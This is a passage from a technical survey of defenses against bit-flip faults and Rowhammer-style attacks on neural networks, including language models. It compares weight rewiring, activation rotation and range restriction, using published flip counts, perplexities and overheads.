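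For this reason, a sharp fall in the success of old flips is weak evidence that the network is harder to attack. Retraining the network from a different random start would also spoil flips computed for the earlier version, without necessarily making the network more robust. A fair test compares the number of flips an attacker needs without reconstruction with the number needed after a new search that includes it. Random faults are an exception. They are not chosen to exploit particular weights, so a test with random flips measures the benefit of averaging directly.

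Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, judged both weight reconstruction and piecewise clustering ineffective against their attack, which makes a network assign images containing a small trigger pattern to a chosen class. On an undefended 8-bit ResNet-20, flipping ten of its 2.2 million bits sent more than 90% of such images to that class, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 90%.

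The attacker in these tests could flip at most one bit in each block of 4,096 weights. That generally rules out two flips in the same small group, so the attack can't have depended on shifting one group's mean with repeated flips. But the attacker also adjusts the trigger pattern and the flips together. Clustering and averaging limit how much a flip changes a weight, but the attacker can search for a pattern that activates the changed weights more strongly, because these defenses don't limit the inputs that multiply the weights.

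## Spreading the load of sensitive channels in transformers

In a linear layer, which multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, a bit flip causes an output error equal to the change in the weight times the input on its channel. Limiting the change in the weight leaves the input the same, so a given flip still causes 30 times as much error on a channel that carries 6 as on one that carries 0.2. Two defenses try to reduce the load on the few very large channels in transformers. Forget and Rewire makes extra copies of individual important connections, and Rotated Robustness mixes the large channels with the others.

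### One channel behind the single-flip failures

The random-fault trials on OPT-125M, in which 26 of 500 runs collapsed, led to the idea of rotating the weights. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen narrowed down the set of flips in representative failed runs, then replayed the remaining flips individually until they found single flips that ruined the model. These flips all hit weights on the same input channel, number 706 in one feed-forward layer. Values on that channel reach about 6, while those on neighboring channels mostly stay within 0.2 of zero.

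They also examined one such flip in each of two larger models. The peak activations in the table come from the text they used for calibration.

| Model | Perplexity, intact | Perplexity after one flip | Peak activation on the channel | Rank of the channel in its layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 25.17 | 2,480 | 7.81 | 2nd of 768 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.18 | 21,800 | 9.44 | 1st of 4,096 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.13 | 428,000 | 141 | 1st of 3,584 |

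The three flips were chosen because they were catastrophic, so they can't be used to estimate how often a flip on a large channel is dangerous. Single-flip tests by Wang and colleagues suggest that such flips are often harmless. One of their five search methods uses activation outliers to find vulnerable weights, but only one of the 64 bits it selected raised Llama-2-7B's perplexity above 1,000, and the same was true for Mistral-7B. The method selects bits from only one block of the network, so it may have missed more damaging ones. For a flip to be dangerous, the affected output presumably also has to matter to later layers.

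Experiments with arithmetic errors suggest the same weakness. In *CREATE*, Xie, Wan and colleagues (2026) simulated a Minecraft-playing agent on a chip whose low voltage causes random computation errors. The language model that plans the agent's tasks began to fail at an error rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁸, while the smaller network that controls its movements tolerated rates up to about 10⁻⁴. This is partly because the controller runs at every step and can correct itself, whereas a bad plan misleads the agent for hundreds of steps. But the planner's most fragile layers were those followed by normalization, which rescales all channels using statistics of the whole vector, so a large error in one channel can distort all the others. One error shifted the mean in the planner's normalization from 5.36 to 9.93. In the controller, which lacks the planner's outliers, an error changed the standard deviation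 only from 7.05 to 7.21.

### Forget and Rewire

Nazari, Makrani and colleagues (2024), in *Forget and Rewire*, began with the gradients that attackers use to rank weights. If a weight connects input $x_j$ to output $y_k$, its gradient is the input times the gradient of the output:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{jk}} = x_j\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial y_k}$$

Halving the input to a weight halves the weight's gradient, so the weight ranks lower on the attacker's list of targets. To keep the output unchanged, another connection has to carry the other half, and transformers have many nearly unused connections that can do this.

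Suppose a neuron has inputs 4, 0 and 3 and weights 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4, so its sum is 3.2. The second input is nearly always zero, so the method "forgets" that connection and overwrites its weight with 0.5, the value of the first. It then sends half of the first input to each copy:

$$2 \times 0.5 + 2 \times 0.5 + 3 \times 0.4 = 3.2$$

A flip that changes the first weight by Δ now changes the sum by 2Δ instead of 4Δ, and an attacker has to hit both copies to get the original effect. However, the third weight, with its input of 3, is now the best target, so the largest change from a single flip has fallen only from 4Δ to 3Δ.

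In a real network, the program computes gradients on a batch of inputs, picks the most important connection, finds idle neurons in the same layer, rewires them and computes the gradients again. A setting called the division factor controls how many ways it splits the activation. The program repeats these steps until it has hardened the whole network, which took between 9 hours for a small image classifier and 237 hours for a language model with 334 million parameters.

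Nazari and colleagues tested three small vision transformers, which are image classifiers built from transformer blocks. The table shows how many bit flips it took to lower accuracy by roughly 27 to 37 percentage points, depending on the dataset.

| Dataset | Flips found on the ordinary network: before → after rewiring | Flips found with the deployed network's gradients: before → after rewiring |
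|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 75 → 282 | 38 → 99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 112 → 371 | 86 → 210 |
| CIFAR-100 | 108 → 562 | 89 → 370 |

Rewiring multiplied the number of flips an attack needed by 3.3 to 5.2 when the attacker ignored the rewiring, and by 2.4 to 4.2 when the attacker used gradients from the rewired network. An attacker who also knew which connections were copies needed only 1.68 times as many flips as on an ordinary network, in a test that stopped at a 10% loss of accuracy. Much of the benefit therefore depends on keeping the rewiring map secret, and Nazari and colleagues suggest storing it in protected on-chip memory.

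Rewiring lowered accuracy by 0.1 points on MNIST and 1.97 on ImageNet, and added up to 9.3% to storage and 4.5% to inference time. Heavy rewiring also made the models easier to fool with slightly altered images.

Copying one connection at a time is a slow way to deal with a channel like number 706, because 3,072 weights share that input, one for each of the layer's outputs. When Liu and Chen tested Forget and Rewire on language models, they rewired 0.05% of the connections to limit the overhead. In a layer this size, that is about 1,180 connections across all 768 channels.

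### Rotating activations and weights together

A rotation changes the input to every weight on a channel at once. Mathematically, it is multiplication by an orthogonal matrix Q, one whose transpose undoes it, so that QQᵀ is the identity. Inserting this product between the activations X and the weights W changes nothing:

$$Y = XW = X(QQ^{\top})W = (XQ)(Q^{\top}W)$$

The computer stores QᵀW in place of W and multiplies the activations by the rotation matrix Q as the network runs. This gives exactly the same output as W before rounding, but rounding the new weights to 8 bits introduces slightly different errors. These errors seem harmless, since Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 5.18 before the rotation and 5.20 after the rotation and 30 chosen bit flips.

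A flip in the stored matrix now meets a rotated input, so a good Q makes the entries of that input as even as possible. Rotation preserves a vector's length. If a lone value a spreads evenly over d channels, each must therefore carry c such that dc² = a²:

$$c = \frac{a}{\sqrt d}, \qquad \frac{6}{\sqrt{768}} \approx 0.22$$

One matrix that does this is a Householder reflection, a mirror that swaps the axis e of the large channel with the direction u in which all channels are equal:

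$$H = I - 2vv^{\top}, \qquad v = \frac{e-u}{\lVert e-u\rVert}, \qquad u = \frac{(1,\dots,1)}{\sqrt d}$$

The values in other channels add to these 0.22s or partly cancel them. If the other 767 values were spread evenly between −0.2 and 0.2, a typical rotated value would be about 0.25. *Pushing the Limits of Block Rotations in Post-Training Quantization* (2026) gives a worst-case bound for Hadamard rotations, which also spread a lone value evenly: no rotated value can exceed the sum of the original absolute values divided by √d. The bound is weak in this example, at about 3. In practice, the paper reports that rotation reduced the outliers for every token sampled from Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, including tokens for which the theory gave no guarantee. *Understanding LLM Quantization through Activation-Guided Compensation and Orthogonal Residuals* (2026) points out that several large channels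 are a harder case because their contributions can line up under a fixed rotation. For example, four channels at 6 could produce a rotated value of 0.87.

Rotation doesn't reduce the mean squared error from a random flip. In the example of the lone 6, suppose a flip changes a randomly chosen weight by Δ. Without rotation, one flip in 768 causes an error of 6Δ and the others cause none. With rotation, every flip causes an error of 0.22Δ. The mean squared error is 0.047Δ² in both cases because rotation preserves the sum of squares. But networks tolerate many small errors much better than a few large ones, and rotation leaves no exceptionally large channel for an attacker to target.

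Mixing the weights may also reduce how much each flip changes a weight. It tends to shrink the largest weights relative to the rest, which lowers the quantization scale. Liu and Chen did not measure how much of the protection comes from this.

### Mixing some channels more than others

Multiplying by a full 768 × 768 matrix before every layer would be expensive. Liu and Chen instead build Q from a small operation on two channels:

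$$(a,\,b) \;\to\; \left(\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2},\; \frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

Three rounds of it spread a lone 6 over eight channels.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mix within pairs | 4.24 | 4.24 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mix within fours | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mix all eight | 2.12 | 2.12 | 2.12 | 2.12 | 2.12 | 2.12 | 2.12 | 2.12 |

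Each round doubles the number of channels that share the value and divides its size by √2, so after r rounds the value is smaller by a factor of 2^(r/2).

Most channels don't need every round. The method records each channel's peak activation on 128 passages of 2,048 tokens and sorts the channels by that peak. Channels whose peak is more than six standard deviations above the layer's average peak get the full number of rounds, if the peak is also more than twice the average and greater than 1 in absolute value. Channels whose peak is below a set fraction β of this threshold get a minimum number, which is three rounds in a group of 512 channels and five in a group of 4,096. The rest get an intermediate number. Sorting puts channels that need many rounds next to each other, so the program can skip whole groups in the rounds they don't need. If the eight channels above needed 3, 3, 2, 2, 1,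 1, 1 and 1 rounds, the mixing would take 7 pair operations instead of 12.

Group sizes must be powers of two, so the method splits OPT-125M's 768 channels into groups of 512 and 256. It spreads a sensitive channel in the larger group over 512 channels, which reduces a lone value of 6 to 0.27, compared with 0.22 if it were spread over all 768.

### Random flips

Liu and Chen ran 1,000 trials on each of four models at a bit error rate of 0.0003, which flipped between 0.86 million and 15.7 million bits per trial, depending on the model. They counted a perplexity above 100 as a failure. For comparison, they included QuaRot, a rotation that other researchers developed for quantization.

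| Model | Failures, undefended | Worst perplexity, undefended | Worst, Forget and Rewire | Worst, QuaRot | Worst, Rotated Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2 | 226 | 30.4 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 153 | 20.4 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 934 | 9.2 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34 | 32,500 | 11.4 | 8.4 | 8.4 |

None of the three defenses had a failure. This is strong evidence for Qwen2.5-7B, where failures fell from 34 to zero. For the other models, one or two failures in 1,000 could disappear by chance, so the worst perplexities are more informative. These are clearly lower with rotation, as expected if rotation turns rare large errors into common small ones.

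### Searched flips

For the main test, Liu and Chen ran progressive bit search on eight language models and stopped after 100 flips. They repeated the search for each defense, using the gradients of the weights as stored, so the attack accounted for the rotation. Undefended models passed a perplexity of 100 within 2 to 18 flips, and those with Forget and Rewire did so within 46 flips.

| Model | Flips to pass perplexity 100, QuaRot | Flips to pass perplexity 100, Rotated Robustness |
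|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 40 | 79 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 43 | more than 100 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 80 | 99 |
| Five larger models, with about 1 to 14 billion parameters | more than 100 | more than 100 |

The rotated models kept their abilities as well as their perplexity. After 100 flips, Qwen2.5-7B with Rotated Robustness still answered 71.5% of a set of exam questions correctly, close to its accuracy before the attack. However, Liu and Chen reused the flips from the perplexity search, and flips chosen to lower exam accuracy might do more damage.

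A control experiment supports their explanation. They kept the same mixing pattern but assigned channels to it at random instead of by peak activation. After 100 flips, Llama-2-7B's perplexity was 181,000 with random assignment and 5.31 with sorting, and sorting gave the lower perplexity in all 12 comparisons across four models. In a 4,096-channel layer, a large channel that gets only the minimum five rounds of mixing shrinks by a factor of 5.7, compared with 64 for full mixing, so Llama-2-7B's peak of 9.44 would fall to about 1.7 instead of 0.15. Partial rotation is evidently not enough if the largest channels get too little of it.

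The count of 100 flips is weaker evidence of how well rotation resists other search methods. In tests by Wang and colleagues, AttentionBreaker found far more damaging bits in an undefended Llama-2-7B than progressive bit search did. Rotation could resist AttentionBreaker just as well, but Liu and Chen's flip counts come only from progressive bit search.

They also considered an attacker who knows the rotation and wants to reproduce one of the original single-flip failures. This took 1,906 bit changes in OPT-125M, 6,133 in Qwen2.5-7B and 12,197 in Llama-2-7B, compared with at most 6 for Forget and Rewire. The attack needs so many because rotation turns a change of 128 steps in one weight into a change of about 6 steps in each of 512 weights in OPT-125M, and spreads it over more weights in the larger models.

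Reproducing the old error exactly is inefficient, though, because an attacker only needs an output error of similar size. Liu and Chen caution that their counts are not a lower bound. In OPT-125M, each of the 512 weights is multiplied by about 1/23 of the large value. Roughly 23 top-bit flips in weights that feed the same output, all changing it in the same direction, should therefore have a similar effect whenever that channel is large. This estimate ignores any change in the quantization scale, and nobody has tested it, but it is much closer to the 79 flips that the search needed than to 1,906.

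### An ordinary quantization rotation does nearly as well

Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024) designed *QuaRot* to store a language model's weights and activations in four bits, not to defend against bit flips. Outliers make four-bit storage difficult because one huge value forces a coarse scale on all the others. QuaRot removes them with a d × d Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all 1/√d or −1/√d. The matrix mixes every channel with all the others, and the method needs no sample text to identify the sensitive ones. Ashkboos and colleagues found no loss of quality in Llama-2 models with 8-bit weights and simple rounding.

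On five of the eight models, neither QuaRot nor Rotated Robustness failed within 100 flips, so the test can't show which is stronger there. It does show that most of the protection comes from the rotation itself, not from choosing how much to mix each channel. Anyone already running a model with QuaRot probably has much of this protection unintentionally.

The tailored mixing did better on the three smallest models, but its advantage depends partly on β. Liu and Chen chose β = 0.15 for models with fewer than a billion parameters after comparing several values on OPT-125M and SmolLM2-360M, both of which were also in the main test. With β = 0.30, SmolLM2-360M passed a perplexity of 100 between 30 and 50 flips, about the same as with QuaRot. OPT-125M still lasted longer than with QuaRot, failing between 50 and 75 flips. A fairer test would fix β first and attack small models that weren't used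 to choose it.

Speed is a clearer advantage. Liu and Chen measured the extra time on an Nvidia H200 graphics card processing eight prompts at once, each about 2,048 tokens long.

| Extra cost | Forget and Rewire | QuaRot | Rotated Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the prompt | 149–759% | 14–68% | 5–14% |
| Generating a token | 51–221% | 4–15% | 0.5–10% |
| Storage | 1.4% | 0.02–0.10% | 0.10–0.58% |

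Liu and Chen timed Forget and Rewire using their own GPU implementation. Nazari and colleagues, who proposed the method, had already said that it needs optimized code for models with billions of parameters.

Part of QuaRot's rotation adds no computation at run time. Many language models normalize a vector by dividing it by its length, which rotation doesn't change. One block can therefore pass a rotated vector to the next if the weights on both sides already include the rotation. Only the rotations inside a block need computing as the model runs. Rotated Robustness uses a different Q for each layer, so it has to rotate the activations every time.

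Xie and colleagues used only the free rotation, with a plain Hadamard matrix, to protect their planner from computation errors. They assumed error correction would protect the memory, so their work doesn't show how well the rotation resists flipped weights. But the three single-flip failures that Liu and Chen traced were all in layers that read the vector passed between or within blocks after normalization, where the free rotation acts. Testing this rotation alone under progressive bit search would show whether the extra work at run time is worth it.

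### What the rotation leaves exposed

All these tests on language models allow flips only in the 8-bit weights of linear layers, and not in the quantization scales, word embeddings or normalization weights, which an attacker may also be able to reach. Rotated Robustness can't cover the normalization weights because multiplying each channel by its own factor and then rotating gives a different result from rotating first. QuaRot avoids separate normalization weights by merging them into the neighboring matrices before rotating.

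Attackers could also target the rotation data. For each input channel, Rotated Robustness uses six bytes to store a position in the sorted order, a number of rounds and a sign. An error in one of these entries affects every output of the layer. A wrong sign, for example, has the same effect as reversing the sign of every stored weight on that channel. The method stores each sign in a full byte, where a flip of the top bit turns 1 into −127. If the program multiplies by that byte directly, the flip creates the kind of outlier that the rotation was meant to remove. Using a single bit for each sign would prevent this. Checking all the rotation data for errors should add little overhead, since the data takes up only 12 kibibytes for a layer with 4 mebibytes of weights.

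The choice of sensitive channels also depends on the calibration text. Liu and Chen tested only text models, and they note that images may activate different channels in a model that handles both text and images. A channel with low activation during calibration would get only the minimum mixing, so a flip there could do more damage than Liu and Chen measured. QuaRot doesn't have this problem because it mixes all channels equally.

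## Limiting activations to their normal range

Rotation reduces the damage a flipped weight does inside its own layer. Range restriction acts on the layer's output, replacing any activation outside its normal bounds with a value inside them. This reduces an enormous error to a moderate one before it reaches the next layer. Weight clipping limits the stored weights during training and does not limit the activations.

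### Choosing a replacement value

To set the bounds, the designer runs clean data, usually a sample of the training images, through the trained network and records the smallest and largest values that each protected layer produces. When the network is in use, the program compares every activation in these layers with the bounds and replaces any that fall outside them. The basic version doesn't change the weights, so it needs no retraining.

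Suppose a ReLU neuron's output stays between 0 and 6 on all the clean data. On one image it should output 2, but a flipped bit raises the output to 400. Saturation replaces the 400 with the nearest bound, 6, while zeroing replaces it with 0. The table shows what happens if the next layer multiplies this output by 0.5.

| Treatment | Output passed on | Error in the output | Error in the next layer's sum |
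|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | +398 | +199 |
| Saturation | 6 | +4 | +2 |
| Zeroing | 0 | −2 | −1 |

If the correct value is v, saturation is off by 6 − v and zeroing by v. The difference between their mean squared errors is

$$E[(6-v)^2] - E[v^2] = 36 - 12\,E[v]$$

Zeroing is therefore the better guess whenever the neuron's average output is below 3, half its bound. It usually is, because ReLU outputs are often zero and mostly small. Saturation is better when an undamaged neuron exceeds its bound. If an unusual image pushes the output to 6.3, for example, saturation causes an error of 0.3, while zeroing causes an error of 6.3.

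### Ranger

Later studies most often compare against Ranger, a saturating method that Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020) designed for random hardware faults in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*. The design relies on the fact that most operations in a network are monotone, so a larger input error tends to produce a larger output error. An error usually has to start large to change the final answer, and if the program shrinks it early on, the network can tolerate what remains.

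Ranger bounds the output of every activation function, using the largest values found on 20% of the training data. These bounds alone are not enough, because faults can also occur in the operations between activation functions. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the first ReLU has a bound of 10 and the second has a bound of 1,000. A max-pooling step between them, which keeps the largest of several neighboring values, should output 2, but a fault changes this to 1,026. The next convolution spreads the error to all its channels, and the second ReLU only lowers the resulting values to 1,000.

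Pooling can't produce a value larger than its largest input, so the first ReLU's bound of 10 also holds for the pooling step. Enforcing the bound there would leave the channels at 10 instead of 1,000. Ranger therefore applies an activation function's bounds to any max-pooling, average-pooling or reshaping step that follows it. If an operation joins the outputs of two activation functions, Ranger uses the smaller of the two lower bounds and the larger of the two upper bounds.

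Chen and colleagues tested eight networks by flipping random bits in newly computed values. They assumed that error correction would protect the stored weights. The main tests used 32-bit fixed-point numbers, which are integers with the binary point in a set position. A silent error is a wrong answer that comes without a crash or warning. This means a misclassified image for the classifiers and a steering angle that is off by more than a threshold for the two driving networks. The driving networks' error rates are averages over thresholds from 15 to 120 degrees.

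| Test | Silent errors, unprotected | Silent errors, Ranger |
|---|---|---|
| Six classifiers, one flip | 14.92% | 0.44% |
| Two driving networks, one flip | 23.76% | 2.49% |
| All eight networks, 16-bit numbers, one flip | 15.11% | 0.93% |
| Two classifiers, two to five flips | 47.55% | 0.87% |
| Two driving networks, two to five flips | 58.38% | 6.97% |

The single-flip result for the driving networks seems to depend on retraining one of them. Nvidia's Dave network originally output its steering angle in radians, through a function that Chen and colleagues found very sensitive to small errors. Ranger lowered this network's rate only from 20.42% to 7.35%. They then trained a version that outputs degrees. The 23.76% in the table is the average of the retrained version (22.54%) and the other driving network (24.98%). With the original Dave, the average would still have fallen sharply, from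 22.7% to 3.9%.

Ranger increases the number of floating-point operations by an average of 0.530%. The measured time per input rose by about 2.4%, from 9.41 to 9.64 milliseconds. Clean accuracy did not fall in any of the eight networks. In VGG-16, undamaged values exceeded a bound in only 5 of 50,000 cases.

Chen and colleagues also tried zeroing on VGG-16 but rejected it after three of five inputs were misclassified. The five inputs were probably those in which undamaged values exceeded a bound. If so, zeroing would have made only three correct answers in 50,000 wrong, which is a weak reason to reject it.

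A designer can also set the bounds below the observed maximum. In the retrained Dave network, bounds at the 99.9th percentile reduced the share of faults that moved the steering angle by more than 120 degrees from 2.23% to 0.27%. They also raised the average steering error without faults from 2.65 to 2.88 degrees.

### Searching for lower thresholds

A year earlier, Hoang, Hanif and Shafique (2019), in *FT-ClipAct*, had proposed zeroing, with a more systematic way of choosing the threshold T. Their activation function is

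$$f(x) = \begin{cases} x & 0 \le x \le T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Lowering T catches more errors, but if T is too low, the function also removes values the network needs. Hoang and colleagues found that the best threshold was always below the largest value observed on clean data.

To compare thresholds, they simulate random faults at several rates and plot the network's accuracy against the fault rate. Each threshold's score is the area under this curve, scaled so that perfect accuracy at every rate would give 1. The search begins with the interval from 0 to the observed maximum and scores four evenly spaced thresholds. It then keeps the part of the interval around the best one and repeats.

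If the maximum is 9, the search first tries thresholds of 0, 3, 6 and 9. If 3 scores best, the search continues between 0 and 6, trying 0, 2, 4 and 6. If 4 then scores best, it continues between 2 and 6. It stops when neighboring thresholds score almost the same or after a set number of rounds, then moves on to the next layer. This takes many simulated runs, but it needs only part of the validation set and no training data, so a company could apply it to a network it bought.

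The faults in these tests were random flips in the stored weights, which is a harsher test than Ranger's. Hoang and colleagues don't name the number format, but they used PyTorch, which defaults to 32-bit floating point. At a bit error rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, zeroing raised the average accuracy of AlexNet, an early image classifier, from 51.16% to 69.36% on CIFAR-10, close to its clean accuracy of 72.8%. The worst cases improved more. At a tenth of that rate, the worst of 50 unprotected runs was 13.66% accurate, while the worst protected run stayed near the clean accuracy.

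VGG-16 had a clean accuracy of 82.8%, and its gain at 5 × 10⁻⁷ was 69.49 percentage points. The unprotected network must therefore have been close to chance, and the protected one close to its clean accuracy. Hoang and colleagues give no figures for the overhead.

*Transient Fault Tolerant Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2024) criticizes tuned thresholds because they may fall below values that occurred in training and so change the network's answers even when there are no faults. Its method instead has each activation function record its largest output during training and afterwards zero anything above it. This avoids a separate profiling run but gives up the extra protection of a lower threshold.

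### Saturating, zeroing and rescaling compared

Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021) compared saturation and zeroing with three methods of their own in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*. Some of these use the rest of the feature map, the grid of outputs that one filter produces as it slides across the image. The table shows what each method does to the neuron that should output 2 but outputs 400.

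| Method | What replaces 400, with a bound of 6 |
|---|---|
| Saturation | 6 |
| Zeroing | 0 |
| Rescaling | 6 if 400 is the largest value in its feature map, less otherwise |
| Backflip | 2 |
| Averaging | The mean at the same position in the layer's undamaged feature maps |

Rescaling keeps different out-of-range values distinct. If a map's values run from 0 to 400 and the upper bound is 6, rescaling turns 400 into 6 and 200 into 3. The largest error still ends up at the bound, though, and values already within the bounds don't change, so an undamaged 5 is now larger than the value that was 200.

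Backflip is designed to infer which bit flipped. In 32-bit floating point, turning the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a value by 2¹²⁸, and doing the same to the next bit multiplies it by 2⁶⁴. A result more than 2⁶⁴ times the bound can therefore come only from the top bit, which is 0 only in numbers smaller than 2. The original value was therefore small, so backflip returns 0. It returns 2 for results between twice the bound and 2⁶⁴ times the bound, and it returns the bound for results between the bound and twice the bound. The 2 it returns in the table matches the original value only by coincidence.

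Geissler and colleagues tested ResNet-50, VGG-16 and AlexNet on ImageNet images, using 32-bit floating-point numbers. They flipped one or ten random sign or exponent bits in either the stored weights or the layers' outputs. Ten flips in the weights made the unprotected networks misclassify at least half of the images they had classified correctly. Zeroing, backflip and averaging all reduced this share to about 1% or less. Saturation was much less effective, especially in VGG-16 and AlexNet, and rescaling fell in between. With flips in the outputs, zeroing and backflip kept the share below 0.5%, and saturation did nearly as well except in AlexNet.

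Saturation probably did poorly against weight flips for two reasons. First, the bounds were between 1 and 45 in ResNet-50 but reached 170 in AlexNet and 360 in VGG-16, so a saturated value in the latter two networks was still very large. Second, a damaged weight affects every position in its filter's feature map, and saturation can fill much of that map with the largest allowed value. Zeroing switches off the damaged part instead, and networks usually lose little accuracy when one of their many feature maps is missing. This second problem did not arise in Ranger's own tests, where each flip changed a single computed value.

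They also measured how well the bounds detect harmful flips. With one random bit flip in a 32-bit weight, the networks misclassified about 2% of the images. In roughly 99% or more of these misclassifications, at least one activation had left its normal range. Nearly all the harmful flips hit the top exponent bit.

Some flips produce infinity or "not a number", which have no sensible replacement based on size. Geissler and colleagues count runs with these values separately and assume that the system can run the network again or switch to a fallback. With ten weight flips, 22% of runs on VGG-16 and 26% on AlexNet produced such values despite range restriction. Running the network again helps if the error was in a temporary value, but a flipped weight stays wrong until someone reloads it.

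They also used traffic-camera images to check whether the remaining mistakes were more dangerous, for example by mistaking a pedestrian for background. Range restriction reduced dangerous mistakes about as much as harmless ones. They give no timings because PyTorch has a fast built-in operation for saturation but needs three separate steps for zeroing, which would make the comparison unfair. Of the five methods, saturation and zeroing need the fewest operations, and rescaling appears to need the most.

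### A separate bound for each neuron

A single bound for a whole layer must be high enough for its most active neuron. If one neuron reaches 20 on clean data and another never exceeds 2, a shared bound of 20 lets an error push the second neuron's output to ten times its normal maximum. In *FitAct*, Ghavami, Sadati and colleagues (2021) found that the neurons in a layer of VGG-16 have very different maxima, and gave each neuron its own bound λᵢ.

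A network can have far too many neurons for anyone to tune these bounds by hand, so FitAct learns them by gradient descent. Ordinary zeroing is unsuitable for this because it drops abruptly from the bound to zero. FitAct uses a smooth version, which can be written as

$$f_i(x) = \max\left(0,\; \frac{x}{1+e^{\kappa(x-\lambda_i)}}\right)$$

where κ sets how steeply the function falls. (The published formula is equivalent to this if its slope coefficient is negative. With a positive one, it would block small values and pass large ones.) For λᵢ = 6 and κ = 10, an input of 5 comes out almost unchanged, an input of 7 comes out as 0.0003, and 400 becomes zero. An input of exactly 6 comes out as 3, so a neuron that needs to reach 6 must have a bound slightly above it.

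The weights stay fixed during this second stage of training. Each bound starts at the neuron's maximum on the training data, and training adjusts the bounds to minimize

$$L + \frac{\zeta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i^2$$

where L is the usual classification loss, N is the number of neurons and ζ sets how strongly training favors low bounds. The second term pushes all the bounds down, while the classification loss resists when a bound begins to remove useful values. Training stops before the loss of accuracy exceeds a chosen limit. This stage adds about 6% to 7% to the original training time.

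Ghavami and colleagues flipped random bits in the weights, biases and bounds. They stored these as 32-bit fixed-point numbers with 15 bits before the binary point, so a single flip could change a weight by more than 16,000. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a bit error rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, or roughly 2,300 flips in a ResNet-50 with 23.5 million parameters. The last two columns give FitAct's overhead.

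| Network | Clean accuracy | Zeroing, one bound per layer | FitAct | Extra time | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 95.03% | 52.47% | 84.81% | 10.7% | 5.3% |
| VGG-16 | 93.57% | 61.63% | 90.28% | 5.2% | 2.9% |

Ranger stopped helping at rates above 10⁻⁷. Ghavami and colleagues explain that Ranger replaces a faulty value with a large positive bound, which still spreads through the network. This agrees with Geissler and colleagues' results for weight flips.

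FitAct's advantage over zeroing may be smaller than it looks. Ghavami and colleagues say the earlier method sets its threshold at the layer's observed maximum, but Hoang and colleagues search for a lower threshold. If the comparison left out this search, part of FitAct's advantage comes from using lower thresholds, not from using a separate threshold for each neuron.

### Transformers

Adapting range restriction to transformers takes more than changing the bounds. In a classifier with ReLU after every layer, an error soon reaches a check. A transformer's attention blocks consist mainly of linear layers with a softmax between them, and checks placed after the softmax miss errors that occur before it.

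Softmax turns a list of scores into weights that add up to 1, and these weights determine how much each position in the input contributes to the result. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a bit flip raises the third score to 400, the weights become 0, 0 and 1. These weights are all within softmax's normal range, but the block's result now depends only on the position that should have mattered least.

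In *Global Clipper*, Syed, Paulitsch and colleagues (2024) therefore also check the linear layers inside the attention blocks, to catch the 400 before it reaches the softmax. They tested this on two transformers that find objects in images, DINO-DETR and Lite-DETR, using 32-bit numbers and random flips in the sign and exponent bits. They mainly measured the share of images on which the detector missed an object, reported one that wasn't there or produced an invalid number.

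In DINO-DETR, zeroing out-of-range values in both kinds of layer reduced this share to nearly 0% for flips in computed values and to less than about 3% for flips in weights. Ranger and ordinary zeroing, which check only the activation functions, did worse. Weight flips lowered the detector's average precision on a driving dataset from 86.9 to 81.6, and the new checks restored it.

In Lite-DETR, zeroing out-of-range values everywhere worked less well than expected, so Syed and colleagues zeroed them after activation functions and saturated them in the linear layers. This reduced faulty detections from 4.5% to 0.5% for flips in computed values. Zeroing may suit linear layers less well because their outputs can be large positive or large negative numbers, whereas the typical output of a ReLU is close to zero.

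Bounds are also harder to set for language models because some of their normal activations are very large. In the OPT-125M layer that Liu and Chen examined, a single bound for all channels has to be at least 7.81, about 39 times what most channels normally reach. An error could raise an activation in one of those channels from 0.1 to 7 without exceeding the bound. In their Qwen2.5-7B layer, a shared bound would have to be at least 141 and would catch only the most extreme errors.

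Giving each channel its own bound would solve this for the small channels and take little memory, but the bound on the large channel would stay loose. Lowering that bound could cut off values that the model's accuracy depends on. Rotating the activations first should help because it spreads the large value over many channels, which allows a much lower bound for all of them.

Checking every layer for every generated token also takes time. In *FT2*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2025) name this overhead and the choice of layers to protect as the two open problems for range restriction. Their method protects only the layers they consider critical. It works while the model runs and bases its protection on the first generated token.

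Any method that learns the normal range from the first token relies on that token being undamaged. This is reasonable for the brief faults in computed values that Sun and colleagues consider, since such a fault is unlikely to occur while the first token is being processed. But a weight that an attacker flipped before the prompt arrived would already have affected that token. Errors can also outlast the step in which they occur. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026), a study of faults in language models, points out that each generated token becomes part of the context for the next, so a wrong but ordinary-looking word can affect the output long after the activations return to normal.

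### Attacks that stay within the bounds

The results so far come from random faults in wide number formats, either floating-point or fixed-point with 16 or 32 bits. These formats can hold very large values, which cause most of the harm from random flips. Range restriction has much less to correct in 8-bit networks.

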